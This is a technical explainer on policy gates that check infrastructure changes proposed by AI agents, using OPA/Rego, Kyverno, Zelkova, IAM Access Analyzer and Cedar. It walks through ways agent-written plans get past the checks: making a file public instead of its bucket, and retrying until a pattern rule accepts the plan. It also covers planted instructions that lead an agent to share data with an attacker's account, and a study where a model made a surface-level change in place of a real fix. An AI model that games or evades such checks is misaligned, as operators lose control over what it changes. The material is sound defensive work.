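An outside engine such as Kyverno connects through a webhook, a setting that specifies which requests the server sends to it. In an example from Kyverno's *Kubernetes Admission Controllers*, the server sends only requests to create Deployments, objects that keep a set of containers running. If the engine doesn't respond within ten seconds, the server refuses the request. The server doesn't send edits to existing Deployments, so with this webhook alone an agent could create a Deployment that follows the rules and then edit it to break them.

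Kubernetes also never uses a webhook to check changes to webhook settings, because a faulty webhook could then lock up the whole cluster, so ordinary permissions have to protect those settings. For rules that need no outside engine, Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* describes a built-in alternative that evaluates CEL expressions inside the server.

The engine receives each object after Kubernetes has filled in the defaults. In another of Kyverno's examples, a short request for one container reaches the engine with an access token attached as storage. A rule that forbids attached storage might therefore accept every hand-written test file and then refuse every real container.

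### A rule against public buckets, and a plan that gets past it

This Rego rule refuses a plan that opens a storage bucket to everyone:

```
package storage

deny contains msg if {
    some r in input.resource_changes
    r.type == "aws_s3_bucket_policy"
    doc := json.unmarshal(r.change.after.policy)
    some s in doc.Statement
    s.Effect == "Allow"
    s.Principal == "*"
    msg := sprintf("%v opens a bucket to everyone", [r.address])
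}
```

Here "input" is the plan. OPA checks the lines in braces against every planned change and every statement in a bucket's policy. Wherever all the lines hold, OPA adds a message to the "deny" list, and the gate rejects any plan with a message on that list.

Suppose an agent proposes to upload a file of invoices and attach a policy to its bucket. Without the fields that the rule ignores, the plan looks like this:

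```
{"resource_changes": [
  {"address": "aws_s3_object.invoices",
   "type": "aws_s3_object",
   "change": {"after": {"bucket": "acme-data", "acl": "private"}}},
  {"address": "aws_s3_bucket_policy.data",
   "type": "aws_s3_bucket_policy",
   "change": {"after": {"bucket": "acme-data",
     "policy": "{\"Statement\": [{\"Effect\": \"Allow\",
       \"Principal\": \"*\", \"Action\": \"s3:GetObject\",
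       \"Resource\": \"arn:aws:s3:::acme-data/*\"}]}"}}}
]}
```

The first change is an upload, so it fails the resource type test and OPA skips it. The second is a bucket policy. OPA parses its text and finds one statement, which allows access to everyone ("*"). OPA adds "aws_s3_bucket_policy.data opens a bucket to everyone" to the list, and the gate rejects the plan.

A second plan leaves the bucket's policy alone and makes the uploaded file itself public:

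```
{"resource_changes": [
  {"address": "aws_s3_object.invoices",
   "type": "aws_s3_object",
   "change": {"after": {"bucket": "acme-data", "acl": "public-read"}}}
]}
```

The only change is an upload, so the type test fails, the list stays empty and the plan passes. Yet anyone can now download the same invoices. (Both plans assume that the public-access blocks are off and that the bucket still accepts access-control lists, an older way of granting access to individual files.)

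A second rule for uploads would close this gap, but others remain. AWS's *Restrict actions with any Principal for S3 buckets* gives an example of a dangerous policy that writes "everyone" as {"AWS": "*"}. This means the same as "*", but the rule's comparison doesn't match it, so the policy passes. The rule also passes a policy whose text is still unknown at plan time, for instance because it contains the identifier of a new bucket. The field is missing from the plan, and Rego treats a test on a missing field as unmet. Rejecting such policies requires a separate rule.

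The same weakness affects firewall rules. One of HashiCorp's sample policies rejects a security group that accepts traffic from 0.0.0.0/0, which covers every IPv4 address. A configuration can list the same addresses as two ranges, 0.0.0.0/1 and 128.0.0.0/1, and neither matches the policy's pattern.

All these rules look for a pattern in one resource, whereas the invariant is about a property of the whole state. A file f is public if

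blocks are off **and** (the bucket's policy opens f **or** f's own access list opens it).

To evaluate this, the checker has to collect every setting that affects the file, including ones the plan does not change. Some may not be in the plan at all; for example, another team's Terraform project might manage the account-level block. OPA can test properties like this one by combining a plan with the recorded state and live data from AWS, but the rule's author has to supply the data and write the logic that connects it. Even then, deciding whether a policy opens a file to outsiders can require reasoning about every possible request. The next section covers solvers that do this.

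Commercial tools have also had trouble connecting resources. HashiCorp's *Terraform AWS Provider 4.0 Refactors S3 Bucket Resource* explains that the single Terraform resource for bucket settings had become hard to manage, so the company moved many of the settings into separate resources. Snyk's *Terraform AWS Provider support* warns that Snyk's scanner may miss a public access list if the list and its bucket are in different files, because the scanner cannot link them. It does report the problem when both are in the same file.

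The same redesign caused false alarms in Regula, another scanner. A user reported on GitHub that Regula flagged a bucket for missing access logs even though one of the new separate resources had turned logging on.

### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

The bucket rule forbids a specific configuration, so it allows any resource type its author did not think of. The author could overlook many, since Terraform's AWS provider had 897 resource types by version 4.0.

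With a permitted list, the gate rejects everything that is not on the list. If the list contains only buckets and bucket policies, the gate rejects the second plan because it includes an upload. It also rejects harmless uploads. Once the team permits uploads, the list must also specify their settings, such as requiring a file's access list to be private. Someone has to review each new service before an agent can use it. A team that finds this too slow can have the gate reject configurations known to be dangerous, allow those known to be safe, and send the rest to a person.

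A rule that refuses by default can still approve changes that nobody explicitly permitted. Open Policy Agent's scoring rule refuses by default, but it adds points only for servers and auto-scaling groups. A plan that creates a public bucket scores zero, so the rule approves it. The condition on identity settings matches only the exact resource type "aws_iam", but the real types have longer names, such as aws_iam_role. A plan that creates an administrator role therefore also scores zero and passes.

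Another of HashiCorp's samples is meant to keep databases to 128 GB or less. The code flags every size except 128 GB, so it refuses smaller databases too. It also examines only databases that the plan creates, updates or leaves unchanged. Terraform records a replacement as a deletion plus a creation, and this combination is not on the rule's list of actions, so a replacement database of any size passes. These are teaching examples, but a live gate with the same mistakes would give no error. Rule writers can catch such mistakes by running each rule on sample plans it should accept and plans it should refuse, and OPA has a test command for this.

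At the admission step, a permitted list works only for the types of object that the webhook sends. Kyverno advises administrators to send only the types they need, and to send everything only as a last resort, because a busy cluster can produce thousands of requests per second. This keeps the server fast, but an object of a type that nobody foresaw gets in unchecked.

### How model-written configuration fares against the rules

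Scanners such as Checkov, Trivy and KICS are rule engines with ready-made rules. Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, ran all three on 1,196 configuration files written by language models and 634 templates written by people. Among files with similar numbers of resources, the models' files had 3.21 to 3.87 times as many findings per resource as the human-written ones, depending on the model and its settings. The ratio was highest for files with one resource, at 4.9. For files with twenty or more, it was 1.4, which could be due to chance.

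More than half of Shaw's tasks asked for something insecure, such as an open port for remote logins. With those tasks excluded, every model's files still had at least 2.4 times as many findings as the human templates. A finding means only that a rule matched, so these ratios do not measure how much harm the files would do.

Whether a file passes also depends heavily on the scanner. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) had seven models write Terraform for 17 tasks involving storage, encryption keys and networks. With the most detailed prompts, which listed the scanners' own rules, 124 of 134 valid files from Claude Opus 4 passed Trivy, but only 31 passed Checkov. No model produced a file that passed Checkov but failed Trivy.

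Part of this difference comes from the pass marks. A file failed Checkov if it broke a single rule, while Trivy's pass mark ignored low-severity findings. An operator who requires a "clean scan" therefore has to specify the scanner and the severity that counts as a failure. Prompting alone was also unreliable. When the prompts did not mention security, none of Claude Opus 4's 134 files passed Checkov and four passed Trivy.

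#### MACOG: OPA and Terraform in the writing process

*Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025) describes MACOG, a system that checks the configuration as part of the process of writing it. MACOG divides the work among eight agents. One drafts the design, another turns it into Terraform code, a third runs OPA rules and a second scanner, and a fourth runs Terraform's plan and apply steps in an isolated test environment. When a check fails, the system uses a structured record of the failure to choose a small edit, so it does not rewrite parts that already work.

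The test was IaC-Eval, a benchmark of 458 infrastructure requests in plain English. GPT-5 scored 12.53 out of 100 when the prompt contained a few worked examples and 54.90 when it contained hints from similar solved tasks. With MACOG it scored 74.02. Removing the agent that runs OPA lowered the score to 61.45, and removing the sandbox lowered it to 56.93. On these figures, the OPA rules and the sandbox run each catch problems that the other misses.

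The figures are provisional, however. The October 2025 paper labels the MACOG column in its main table "placeholder values", although the abstract gives the same numbers as results. IaC-Eval measures whether a configuration does what the user asked, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a safer system.

#### IaC-Guard-V: returning failures to the model

Chauhan (2026), in *IaC-Guard-V*, tested the effect of feedback more directly. The benchmark has 50 Terraform files and 20 Kubernetes files, each of which breaks a different Checkov rule. Three models tried to repair every file under three kinds of prompt, for a total of 630 runs. A repair counted as verified if it passed three gates:

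1. Checkov can still parse the file.
2. The rule that originally failed no longer fails.
3. No rule fails that passed before the repair.

The framework also records how many lines each repair changed, but a repair does not fail for changing many lines. All the Terraform repairs passed the first gate. The table shows the share that passed all three gates.

| Model | Plain request | Rule named, fixed output format | With feedback, up to two retries |
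|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 34% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 32% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 42% | 70% |

In one task, the file lacked disk encryption. Instead of adding it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched off the server's public address, which looks like a security improvement. The second gate caught the mistake, and the model added encryption on its next attempt. With feedback, Claude Opus 4.6 repaired 17 of the 50 Terraform files on the first attempt, 28 more on the second and one on the third.

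Feedback helped most with public exposure, where the share of verified repairs across the three models rose from 17% with the plain request to 94% with feedback. The Kubernetes files were easier to repair. Both Claude models repaired all 20 under every prompt, while Llama repaired 9 with the plain request and all 20 with feedback.

Naming the broken rule without feedback made the Terraform results worse. Chauhan suggests this happened because the model had to fit the whole file into a rigid output format, and because it focused on the named resource and missed the same fault elsewhere in the file.

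The third gate is a before-and-after rule that can miss new violations because it compares only the names of the failed rules for the whole file, not which resources broke them. Suppose a file already contains one public bucket, and a repair to something else makes a second bucket public. The same rule fails before and after, so the gate finds nothing new. The second gate can wrongly report that the original problem remains, as it did in two tasks where another resource in the file broke the same rule.

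The files came from Checkov's test suite, and Checkov both provided the feedback and graded the repairs. The results therefore measure how well models learn to pass Checkov's checks, and another scanner might grade the same repairs differently. None of the models solved the one task that Chauhan identifies as depending on connections between resources. The bucket rule also misses this kind of problem.

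Feedback may steer an agent towards such a gap. Suppose its task is to share the invoices with a business partner, and the gate returns the message "opens a bucket to everyone". If the agent responds by making the file itself public, the change passes the rule. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to evade the rule, because the loop stops at the first version that the rules accept. Chauhan did not test for this.

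Chauhan proposes requiring agreement among several scanners, such as Checkov, KICS and Terrascan. This would help where their rules differ, but would not catch a configuration that none of them covers. The scanners also need upkeep as cloud services change. According to *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners* (2026), Terrascan has been archived since November 2025 and is no longer actively developed.

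## Proving who can reach a resource

To prove that no outsider can read a file, a checker has to consider every possible request, and there are far too many to list. Amazon's Zelkova tool translates access policies into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a formula over strings, numbers and bits, or proves that none exist. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes the method.

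### From policy to formula

An AWS policy is a list of statements. Each statement has an effect (allow or deny), a list of principals, a list of actions, a list of resources and, optionally, some conditions, such as a required source network. A statement matches a request if the request's principal, action and resource each fit an entry in the corresponding list and all the conditions hold. The order of the statements makes no difference. The whole policy becomes

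access = (some allow statement matches) **and not** (some deny statement matches).

The variables are the parts of a request: the principal p, the action a, the resource r and any details that appear in the conditions. The formula is true for exactly the requests that the policy grants.

The translation has to get many small details right. For example, the pattern `ab*bc` matches text that starts with "ab" and ends with "bc", but it doesn't match "abc" because it needs two separate b's. Zelkova adds a condition to exclude that case. The translation represents each IP address as 32 bits. The range 11.22.33.0/24 fixes the first 24 bits and 11.22.0.0/16 fixes only the first 16 of them, so the solver can prove that the second range contains the first. Splitting the internet into 0.0.0.0/1 and 128.0.0.0/1 defeats HashiCorp's sample firewall rule, but a solver could prove that the two ranges cover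 every address, because one contains all addresses whose first bit is 0 and the other contains all those whose first bit is 1.

Some conditions are also weaker than they look. Backes and colleagues compare two policies that let anyone send messages to a queue, provided the messages come from a particular source. The policies are identical except that one has the prefix "ForAllValues" on its condition. With the prefix, the condition also holds when a request includes no source, so anyone can write to the queue by leaving the source out. Zelkova correctly reports that only the policy with the prefix is open to the world.

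### The course-files example

Backes and colleagues also give two policies for a bucket with files from a university course, cs240. Policy X has two statements:

- allow students to read Exam.pdf
- allow teaching assistants to read Exam.pdf and Answer.pdf.

Policy Y also has two:

- allow everyone to read everything under cs240/
- deny students access to Answer.pdf.

Both policies concern only reading, so we can leave out the action and write:

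```
X = (p = students and r = Exam.pdf)
    or (p = assistants and (r = Exam.pdf or r = Answer.pdf))

Y = (r is under cs240/)
    and not (p = students and r = Answer.pdf)
```

X is no more permissive than Y if Y grants every request that X grants. The solver tests this by searching for an exception, a request that makes "X and not Y" true. X grants three requests: a student reading the exam, an assistant reading the exam and an assistant reading the answers. Y's deny statement covers only students reading the answers, so Y grants all three. The solver finds no exception, which proves that X is no more permissive than Y.

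In the other direction, "Y and not X" has many solutions because Y has made the bucket public. For example, a student could read Class-Roster.pdf, or a stranger with no link to the university could read Answer.pdf. Each solution is a counterexample, a concrete request that Y allows and X does not.

Suppose an agent proposes replacing policy X with policy Y, and an engineer tests the change on the users and files named in policy X. All four combinations pass because the two policies give the same results: students can read the exam but not the answers, and assistants can read both. The solver finds the problem because it also checks users and files that neither policy mentions.

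### Two invariants from one comparison

The same comparison can test a policy P against an upper bound. The operator writes a second policy, B, that allows every acceptable request, and the solver searches for a request that P allows but B does not. If none exists, P stays within the bound.

In an example from Backes and colleagues, a university wants people to read course files only from its own network. The bound has one statement that allows reading from that network and another that allows every other action from anywhere, so any request that breaks the bound must be an attempt to read a file from outside the network. X and Y both fail because neither restricts the network. A student who reads the exam from home is a counterexample to both.

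"No public access" is an upper bound of this kind, where B grants access only to trusted parties. It is an invariant on a single state.

The "no new access" check uses the old policy as the bound. If O is the old policy and N the new one, the change passes when "N and not O" has no solution. This applies the before-and-after rule "no one gains access they lacked" to one policy. Replacing X with Y fails the test, but replacing Y with X passes. A change that leaves a public bucket equally public passes this test but fails the upper bound.

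Reversing the comparison checks that a policy grants enough access. If L is a policy that lists the access people need, "L and not P" has no solution when P grants all of it. GuardDuty, Amazon's threat-detection service, uses Zelkova this way to confirm that a new customer's policy includes the permissions the service requires. A gate also needs this lower bound, because a policy that grants nothing passes the other two tests.

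### The checks in IAM Access Analyzer

AWS customers can run these comparisons through IAM Access Analyzer. AWS announced the first custom checks in *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023), then added checks for public access and for access to critical resources (AWS, 2024).

| Check | Input | The policy passes if |
|---|---|---|
| CheckNoNewAccess | The old and new versions of a policy | the new version grants nothing that the old one did not |
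| CheckAccessNotGranted | A policy and a list of sensitive permissions | it grants none of them |
| CheckNoPublicAccess | A policy attached to a resource, and the resource's type | it does not open the resource to the public |

AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* demonstrates CheckNoNewAccess on a policy that lets users start and stop only virtual machines labelled with their own name. The new version lists the same two actions but drops the label condition, so users could stop each other's machines, and the check returns FAIL.

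The same check can enforce an upper bound, because the caller can submit a reference policy in place of the old version. In a second example, the reference policy denies only the handing of certain privileged roles to an AWS service, which can be a way to gain those roles' rights. A developer then proposes an edit that allows this for one of the roles and also adds the permission `dynamodb:Delete*`. The first change fails because it exceeds the reference policy. The second fails CheckAccessNotGranted because its wildcard covers `dynamodb:DeleteTable`, which is on the list of sensitive actions. The checks run in the deployment pipeline before the policy takes effect, and the pipeline posts the results as a comment on the proposed edit.

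In AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess*, PASS means that the new policy allows no new access, while FAIL means that it "might allow new access", so a PASS is the firmer result. The response identifies the statement responsible for a FAIL, but its listed fields do not include a sample request that would be allowed. The agent therefore has to work out for itself who could misuse the statement.

The checks read only policy documents. If an agent uploads a file of invoices and gives the file a "public-read" access list, no policy changes, so AWS's *CheckNoPublicAccess* has nothing to examine. The check also supports only 26 resource types, including buckets, encryption keys and message queues, and returns an error for any other. A gate that receives this error should reject the change or send it to a person.

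### When several policies apply to one request

Access often depends on more than one policy. In *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025) give the example of a role called Ace in account 111 that tries to read from a bucket called Photo in account 222.

| Case | Photo's policy | Ace's policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Grants reading to account 111 | None | Refused |
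| B | None | Grants reading from Photo | Refused |
| C | Grants reading to account 111 | Grants reading from Photo | Allowed |

In case C, account 222 trusts account 111, which passes that access on to Ace. Neither policy alone shows this. If a checker tests whether each policy grants Ace's request, it gets "no" for Photo's policy, which names only account 111, and "yes" for Ace's. It gets the same two results in case B, but AWS refuses the request in B and allows it in C, so no formula that combines the two results can be right in both cases. The checker has to evaluate Photo's policy twice, once with Ace as the principal and once with account 111.

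Comparing versions of a single policy can also miss access that a role gains when a deny statement is deleted. Suppose a role has two policies. One lets it read every bucket, and the other only denies it the customer-data bucket. The second policy grants nothing, so its formula is false for every request, and it stays false if an agent deletes the deny statement. Under the encoding above, comparing the old and new versions of that policy finds no new access, but the role can now read the customer data. The gate can catch this by merging the statements from both policies into one document for before the change and another for after, then comparing the two documents. This works for policies of the same type on the same role, but not for a mixture of types, such as Ace's policy and Photo's.

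Barnett and colleagues built a tool that models the whole decision, using Zelkova for each policy. They tested it against the software that makes AWS's real access decisions on about 1,500 combinations of policies and requests, and the two agreed every time. They also tested a program written from AWS's public documentation, which missed two unusual cases. Amazon has since corrected the documentation. An engineer who builds a checker from a provider's manual could easily make similar mistakes.

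Before changing an organisation-wide policy, one team at Amazon uses the tool to check that the new version permits nothing forbidden and still permits everything the team's applications need. In 2025 the tool was an internal Amazon service, with customer versions planned. Customers who rely on the published checks have to combine policies separately.

### What counts as public

The public-access blocks in the storage example are part of S3's Block Public Access feature, which uses Zelkova to decide whether a bucket's policy is public. According to AWS's *Heads-Up*, Amazon has turned on the feature by default for all new buckets since April 2023.

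Customers switch on Amazon's check for public access with one click, so Amazon cannot ask them whom they trust. D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024) explain in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* that the definition of "public" also had to match customers' intuitions and be precise enough to use in a proof. Amazon therefore works out from the policy itself whom the customer trusts, then checks whether anyone else has access.

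AWS's *Understanding S3 Block Public Access* uses examples to show what a policy can reasonably trust. A policy can trust account 111122223333 because someone owns and controls that account. A policy that trusts everyone named "Andrew" is public, because nobody controls that first name. Similarly, a policy can trust a network with a specific identifier, but a policy that trusts "vpc-*" is public because the pattern matches anyone's network.

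One policy in the same explanation requires the caller to

- have the username Alice
- have a label for the finance department
- belong to some AWS organisation
- use two-factor authentication
- use a secure connection
- connect from the private address 10.20.30.40.

This policy is public because a stranger can create a user named Alice in his own account, give her the label, create an organisation, turn on two-factor authentication and assign the address to a machine in his own private network. A policy that grants access to one specific organisation is not public, even if the organisation has hundreds of thousands of users.

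Checking statements one by one would give the wrong answer for another of these policies. Its first statement allows everyone to read the bucket, and its second denies everyone outside organisation o-12345678. The first looks public on its own, but together they restrict access to the organisation. If an agent removed the second statement, the unchanged first statement would make the bucket public.

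The definition of public access counts any specific account named in a policy as trusted. If an attacker's planted instructions cause an agent to share customer data with account 999988887777, the resulting policy passes the public-access check because it names a fixed account, even though that account belongs to the attacker. The "no new access" rule would catch the change. An operator who wants to keep customer data inside the company therefore needs that rule or an upper bound that lists the permitted accounts.

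A policy statement that grants public access can also do harm without exposing anything. AWS describes a bucket whose policy grants access to an Amazon logging service, to a partner's account and to everyone. If the RestrictPublicBuckets setting is on, S3 treats the whole policy as public and blocks all access from other accounts, including the partner's. In that case, an agent that adds the grant to everyone cuts off the partner without making the data public.

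The feature covers only the policies and access lists on S3 resources. AWS tells customers to inspect the policies on roles and encryption keys separately.

### Counting addresses

The first version of this definition did not work for IP addresses. A company may own a large block of addresses and reasonably trust all of them. The largest block that a single organisation owns, called a /8, contains 2²⁴ addresses, or about 16.8 million. But 256 such blocks make up the whole of the older IPv4 internet, so a policy could list only fixed blocks and still admit everyone. After talking with customers, D’Antoni and colleagues decided to treat a policy as public if it admits more addresses than one /8 block contains.

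They work through a policy with four statements:

1. Allow account 444455556666 from a large range of addresses.
2. Allow anyone with the username Alice from 14.0.0.0/7, which covers every address beginning with 14 or 15.
3. Allow anyone with the username Bob from 20.0.0.0/7, which covers every address beginning with 20 or 21.
4. Deny everyone at an address beginning with 14.

The checker first removes statement 1 because it names a trusted account. It then groups the remaining addresses by how the policy treats them, so testing one address gives the result for its whole group.

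| Addresses beginning with | Number of addresses | Can any request succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2²⁴ | No, statement 4 denies it |
| 15 | 2²⁴ | Yes, for a user named Alice |
| 20 or 21 | 2²⁵ | Yes, for a user named Bob |

The policy admits 2²⁴ + 2²⁵ addresses, about 50 million, so it is public. The solver does not need to check the addresses one at a time.

The total matters because an agent can make a policy public through small edits. A policy that admits exactly one /8 block is not public. Adding a second block of the same size makes it public, even though the same edit would be harmless in an empty policy.

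### Speed, timeouts and lockouts

Wildcards make the general problem PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. No known method solves every such problem quickly, but measurements from Amazon show that real policies are usually much easier.

| Year | What was measured | Time | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Questions to Zelkova | 99% within 160 ms | A few million to tens of millions a day |
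| 2022 | Solver queries from Zelkova | From about 200 ms to tens of seconds | A billion a day |
| 2024 | Public-access checks with address counting | 8 ms on average | 700,000 policies in a test |
| 2025 | Questions about several policies together | Half within 182 ms, 99% within 349 ms | About two million a week |

The 2018 and 2022 volumes count different things, so comparing them does not show a growth rate. Except for the slower queries in 2022, all the listed times are well under a second.

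The analysis is fast partly because many policies never need a solver. *Block Public Access* (Bouchet, Cook and colleagues, 2020) describes a first step that removes all access for trusted parties. The structure of what remains is usually enough to show that the policy is not public. In the 2024 test by D'Antoni and colleagues, a similar step left 225,215 of the 700,000 policies to analyse.

A few questions still take a very long time to answer, including some that look simple. Backes and colleagues tested two general-purpose solvers on whether any text matches the pattern `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. A person can see that none does, because the second pattern is a looser version of the first, but neither solver could produce an answer. The team wrote a third solver for such patterns. Zelkova runs all its solvers at once and uses the first answer.

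If none of the solvers finishes in time, Zelkova returns "unknown", and the public-access check treats the bucket as public. This keeps the check sound: it never passes a state that violates the invariant, as long as its model of the system is correct. But it can also block legitimate users. If an updated solver can no longer prove in time that a bucket is private, S3 starts blocking access from other accounts even though nobody has changed the bucket. Some smart locks depend on these checks, so a timeout could keep people out of their homes.

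Amazon's engineers ran into this problem in 2022 when they tested a new version of one solver. It answered some questions that the old version could not answer within 30 seconds, but timed out on others that the old version had answered. They kept the old version and added an improved release of the new one alongside it. Because the solvers run at the same time, Zelkova can still answer every question it could before, but the engineers have more software to maintain.

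By 2024 the time limit for public-access checks was three seconds. In the test on 700,000 policies, D'Antoni and colleagues recorded 13 timeouts with one way of writing the formula and 7 with another. A timeout does less damage at a gate than on a live bucket, because the gate rejects the proposed change, the current policy stays in force, and the agent can try a simpler version.

Solvers can also contain bugs. Another program can verify a reported counterexample by evaluating the policy on that one request, but verifying that no counterexample exists requires a full mathematical proof. A gate admits a change when the solver reports no counterexample, so a bug that wrongly produces this answer could admit a change that violates the invariant. Amazon's engineers have therefore pressed for solvers that produce such proofs quickly.

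### Cedar, a language designed for analysis

Amazon worked out how to translate AWS's policy language into formulas only after the language existed. It designed a newer language, Cedar, to be analyzable from the start. Developers use Cedar to control access inside their own applications, such as who may view a photo. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents open-source tools that translate Cedar policies into formulas for a solver.

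The translator comes with a proof in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. It shows that a property holds for every possible request if the analysis reports that it holds, and that at least one request violates the property if the analysis reports a violation. A FAIL from CheckNoNewAccess does not guarantee that such a request exists. The proof covers the translation but does not guarantee that the solver will return an answer.

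The tools compare whole sets of policies and report whether the new set is equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable, meaning that each set allows something the other does not. In AWS's example, a photo-sharing application lets people view and comment on

- photos they own
- PNG and JPEG files that are not private.

A developer splits this rule into three to make it easier to read. The first lets owners see their own photos, the second lets everyone see PNG and JPEG files, and the third forbids access to private files. The comparison shows that the new set is less permissive. A forbid rule in Cedar overrides every permission, so owners can no longer see their own private photos. When the developer moves the privacy condition into the second rule and drops the third, the tools prove that the new set is equivalent to the original rule.

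A gate that tested only for new access would have admitted the faulty version, because nobody gained access. An agent that tidies up policies should have to show that the old and new policies allow exactly the same access.

The proof covers the policies but not the data they refer to. The application's database has a field for whether a photo is private. An agent that changes this field from true to false opens the photo to everyone without changing a policy, so the old and new policy sets are still equivalent. To catch this, the gate also has to check changes to any data that the policies use.

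### Whether formal guarantees are worth having here

*Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a 2022 talk at the cloud-security conference fwd:cloudsec, argued that Zelkova's formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space". The speaker's team had built a simplified version of Zelkova from the 2018 paper and used it to work through examples. The talk also argued that a proof is only as good as its specification, and that broad specifications are hard to write when the tool can only compare one policy with another. It still encouraged organisations to adopt such tools, while being realistic about their value.

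The evidence from Amazon partly supports this. Simple processing is enough to answer most public-access questions, and a careful pattern-matching rule would probably handle most policies correctly.

Pattern matching fails on the remaining policies. Powerpipe's *Resource Policy Public Access*, a set of pattern-based checks for AWS, does not evaluate inverse conditions such as StringNotEquals. The policy that allows everyone and then denies everyone outside one organisation depends on a condition of this type. A checker that ignores it must either reject a safe policy or risk accepting an unsafe one. According to Securosis' *Block Public Access Without Pissing People Off*, there are so many ways to expose a bucket that AWS itself has to use automated reasoning to tell whether one is public.

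Rare cases also matter more when an agent writes the policies. An agent that keeps revising a rejected policy until the gate accepts it is much more likely to hit a gap in a pattern-based rule than an engineer who writes a few policies a month, who may never hit one. A sound check has no such gaps for the policies it models, so repeated attempts won't get a policy that violates the invariant accepted.

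The objection about specifications is harder to answer. Suppose the university wants to keep outsiders away from course files. The bound has to list every trusted network, allow every unrelated action and make exceptions for files meant to be public, such as a syllabus, and each exception is another chance to make a mistake. Amazon has avoided the problem for most customers by building in its own definition of "public" and by having Access Analyzer list who outside the account has access, so people can judge the results without writing a specification.

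## Detecting new paths to administrator rights

A solver that compares two policies shows which requests each one allows, but not what a principal could gain by using those permissions. Some permissions let their holder obtain others. AWS gives the example of Alice, who is not allowed to use S3. If she can pass a role with S3 rights to another Amazon service, that service can carry out S3 actions for her.

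Google Cloud describes a broader version of the problem. Its customers attach service accounts, which are identities for software, to virtual machines and deployment pipelines. Anyone who can modify such a machine may be able to act with the attached account's permissions, even without permission to use the account directly. Service accounts can also form chains, where one can impersonate a second, which can impersonate a third.

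Security engineers call a new path to administrator rights a privilege escalation path. To enforce the rule "no new path to administrator rights", a checker has to work out what each principal could obtain in any number of steps.

### The permission graph

We can draw the state as a graph with a node for each principal and each permission. An arrow runs from a principal to every permission it holds, and from a permission to whatever its holder can obtain by using it. A principal reaches a permission if a path of arrows leads from the principal to that permission.

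Let R(s) be the set of pairs (u, p) such that an untrusted principal u can reach a sensitive permission p in state s. "Untrusted" means only that the principal is not supposed to be an administrator. The operator has to list the trusted principals, because otherwise every legitimate administrator's access would count as a violation.

- The invariant is that R(s) contains no pair in which p is an administrator permission.
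- The before-and-after rule is that every pair in R(s′) was already in R(s).

Like "no one gains access they lacked", this before-and-after rule holds across whole sequences of changes. It needs a list of sensitive permissions, or the gate would block every ordinary grant of access. It also does not detect a second route to a permission that the principal can already reach. If a team plans to close an old route, an agent could add another before it closes without creating a new principal-permission pair.

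### A worked example

Dana is a developer who has permission to edit the code of a function called monthly-report. The function runs on Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs on demand. The function's role, report-reader, can read one bucket of sales figures. According to AWS, Lambda takes on a function's role automatically whenever the function is invoked. A schedule invokes monthly-report every night.

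The function starts to fail because it now needs a second bucket, and an engineer asks an agent to fix it. The agent proposes to replace report-reader with ops-admin, a role with full administrator rights. This would fix the error, but it would also change what Dana can reach:

```
Before:  Dana → edit the function's code → report-reader → read sales figures
After:   Dana → edit the function's code → ops-admin → administrator rights
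```

The pair (Dana, administrator rights) is in R(s′) but not in R(s), so the change breaks both rules and the gate rejects it. The gate returns the path in the second line as a counterexample. The agent can then propose letting report-reader read the second bucket. Dana would also gain read access to that bucket, so this change passes only if the bucket's contents are not on the sensitive list.

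The rejected plan changes one setting on one function. Dana's policy and both roles' policies stay the same, so comparing policies before and after the change would show no difference. The gate detects the path regardless of which change comes first. If the function already had ops-admin and the agent proposed letting Dana edit the code, the same path would appear and the gate would reject that change.

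A pattern-based rule does worse here. Datadog, a monitoring company, has a rule for Terraform files that flags roles with permission to edit the code of every function in the account. That pattern would not match Dana's permission, which names a single function.

Some steps toward administrator rights work only under certain conditions. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) explains that editing a function's code gains no new permissions if the function has no role, and that the new code never runs if nothing invokes the function. An agent could therefore complete a path by adding a nightly schedule to a function that nothing else invokes. If the checker can't tell whether anything invokes a function, it is safer to assume that something does.

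### Steps that need several permissions at once

An ordinary path search follows an arrow as soon as it reaches the arrow's starting point, which is wrong for steps that need several permissions together. For example, to gain a role's rights through a new virtual machine, a person needs permission both to start the machine and to give it the role. Datadog Security Labs also lists a route through Bedrock, Amazon's AI service, that needs four permissions. Bishop Fox's *IAM Vulnerable* points out that the permissions for one step may come from different policies, so a tool that reads one policy at a time misses the combination.

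A checker can represent each such step as a rule that adds a permission if a principal holds all the permissions the step requires. It then runs the following calculation for each untrusted principal.

1. Start with the permissions the principal holds directly.
2. Find every rule whose requirements the principal meets, and add the results.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds nothing.

The final set is called a fixed point because another round would leave it unchanged. The calculation always ends because there are finitely many permissions and every round except the last adds at least one.

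Suppose Kim is allowed to add people to a group called Builders and to give virtual machines the ops-admin role. An agent proposes letting Builders start virtual machines. The calculation for Kim in the resulting state is as follows.

| Round | Kim gains | How |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Adding people to Builders; giving ops-admin to machines | Direct permissions |
| 1 | Starting virtual machines | Kim joins Builders |
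| 2 | Administrator rights | Kim starts a machine with ops-admin and uses the role from there |
| 3 | Nothing | No further rule applies |

The gate blocks the change, although neither Kim nor ops-admin appears in the plan. Before the change, the calculation stops after one round because Builders can't start machines.

### TAC: deriving the rules from Amazon's documentation

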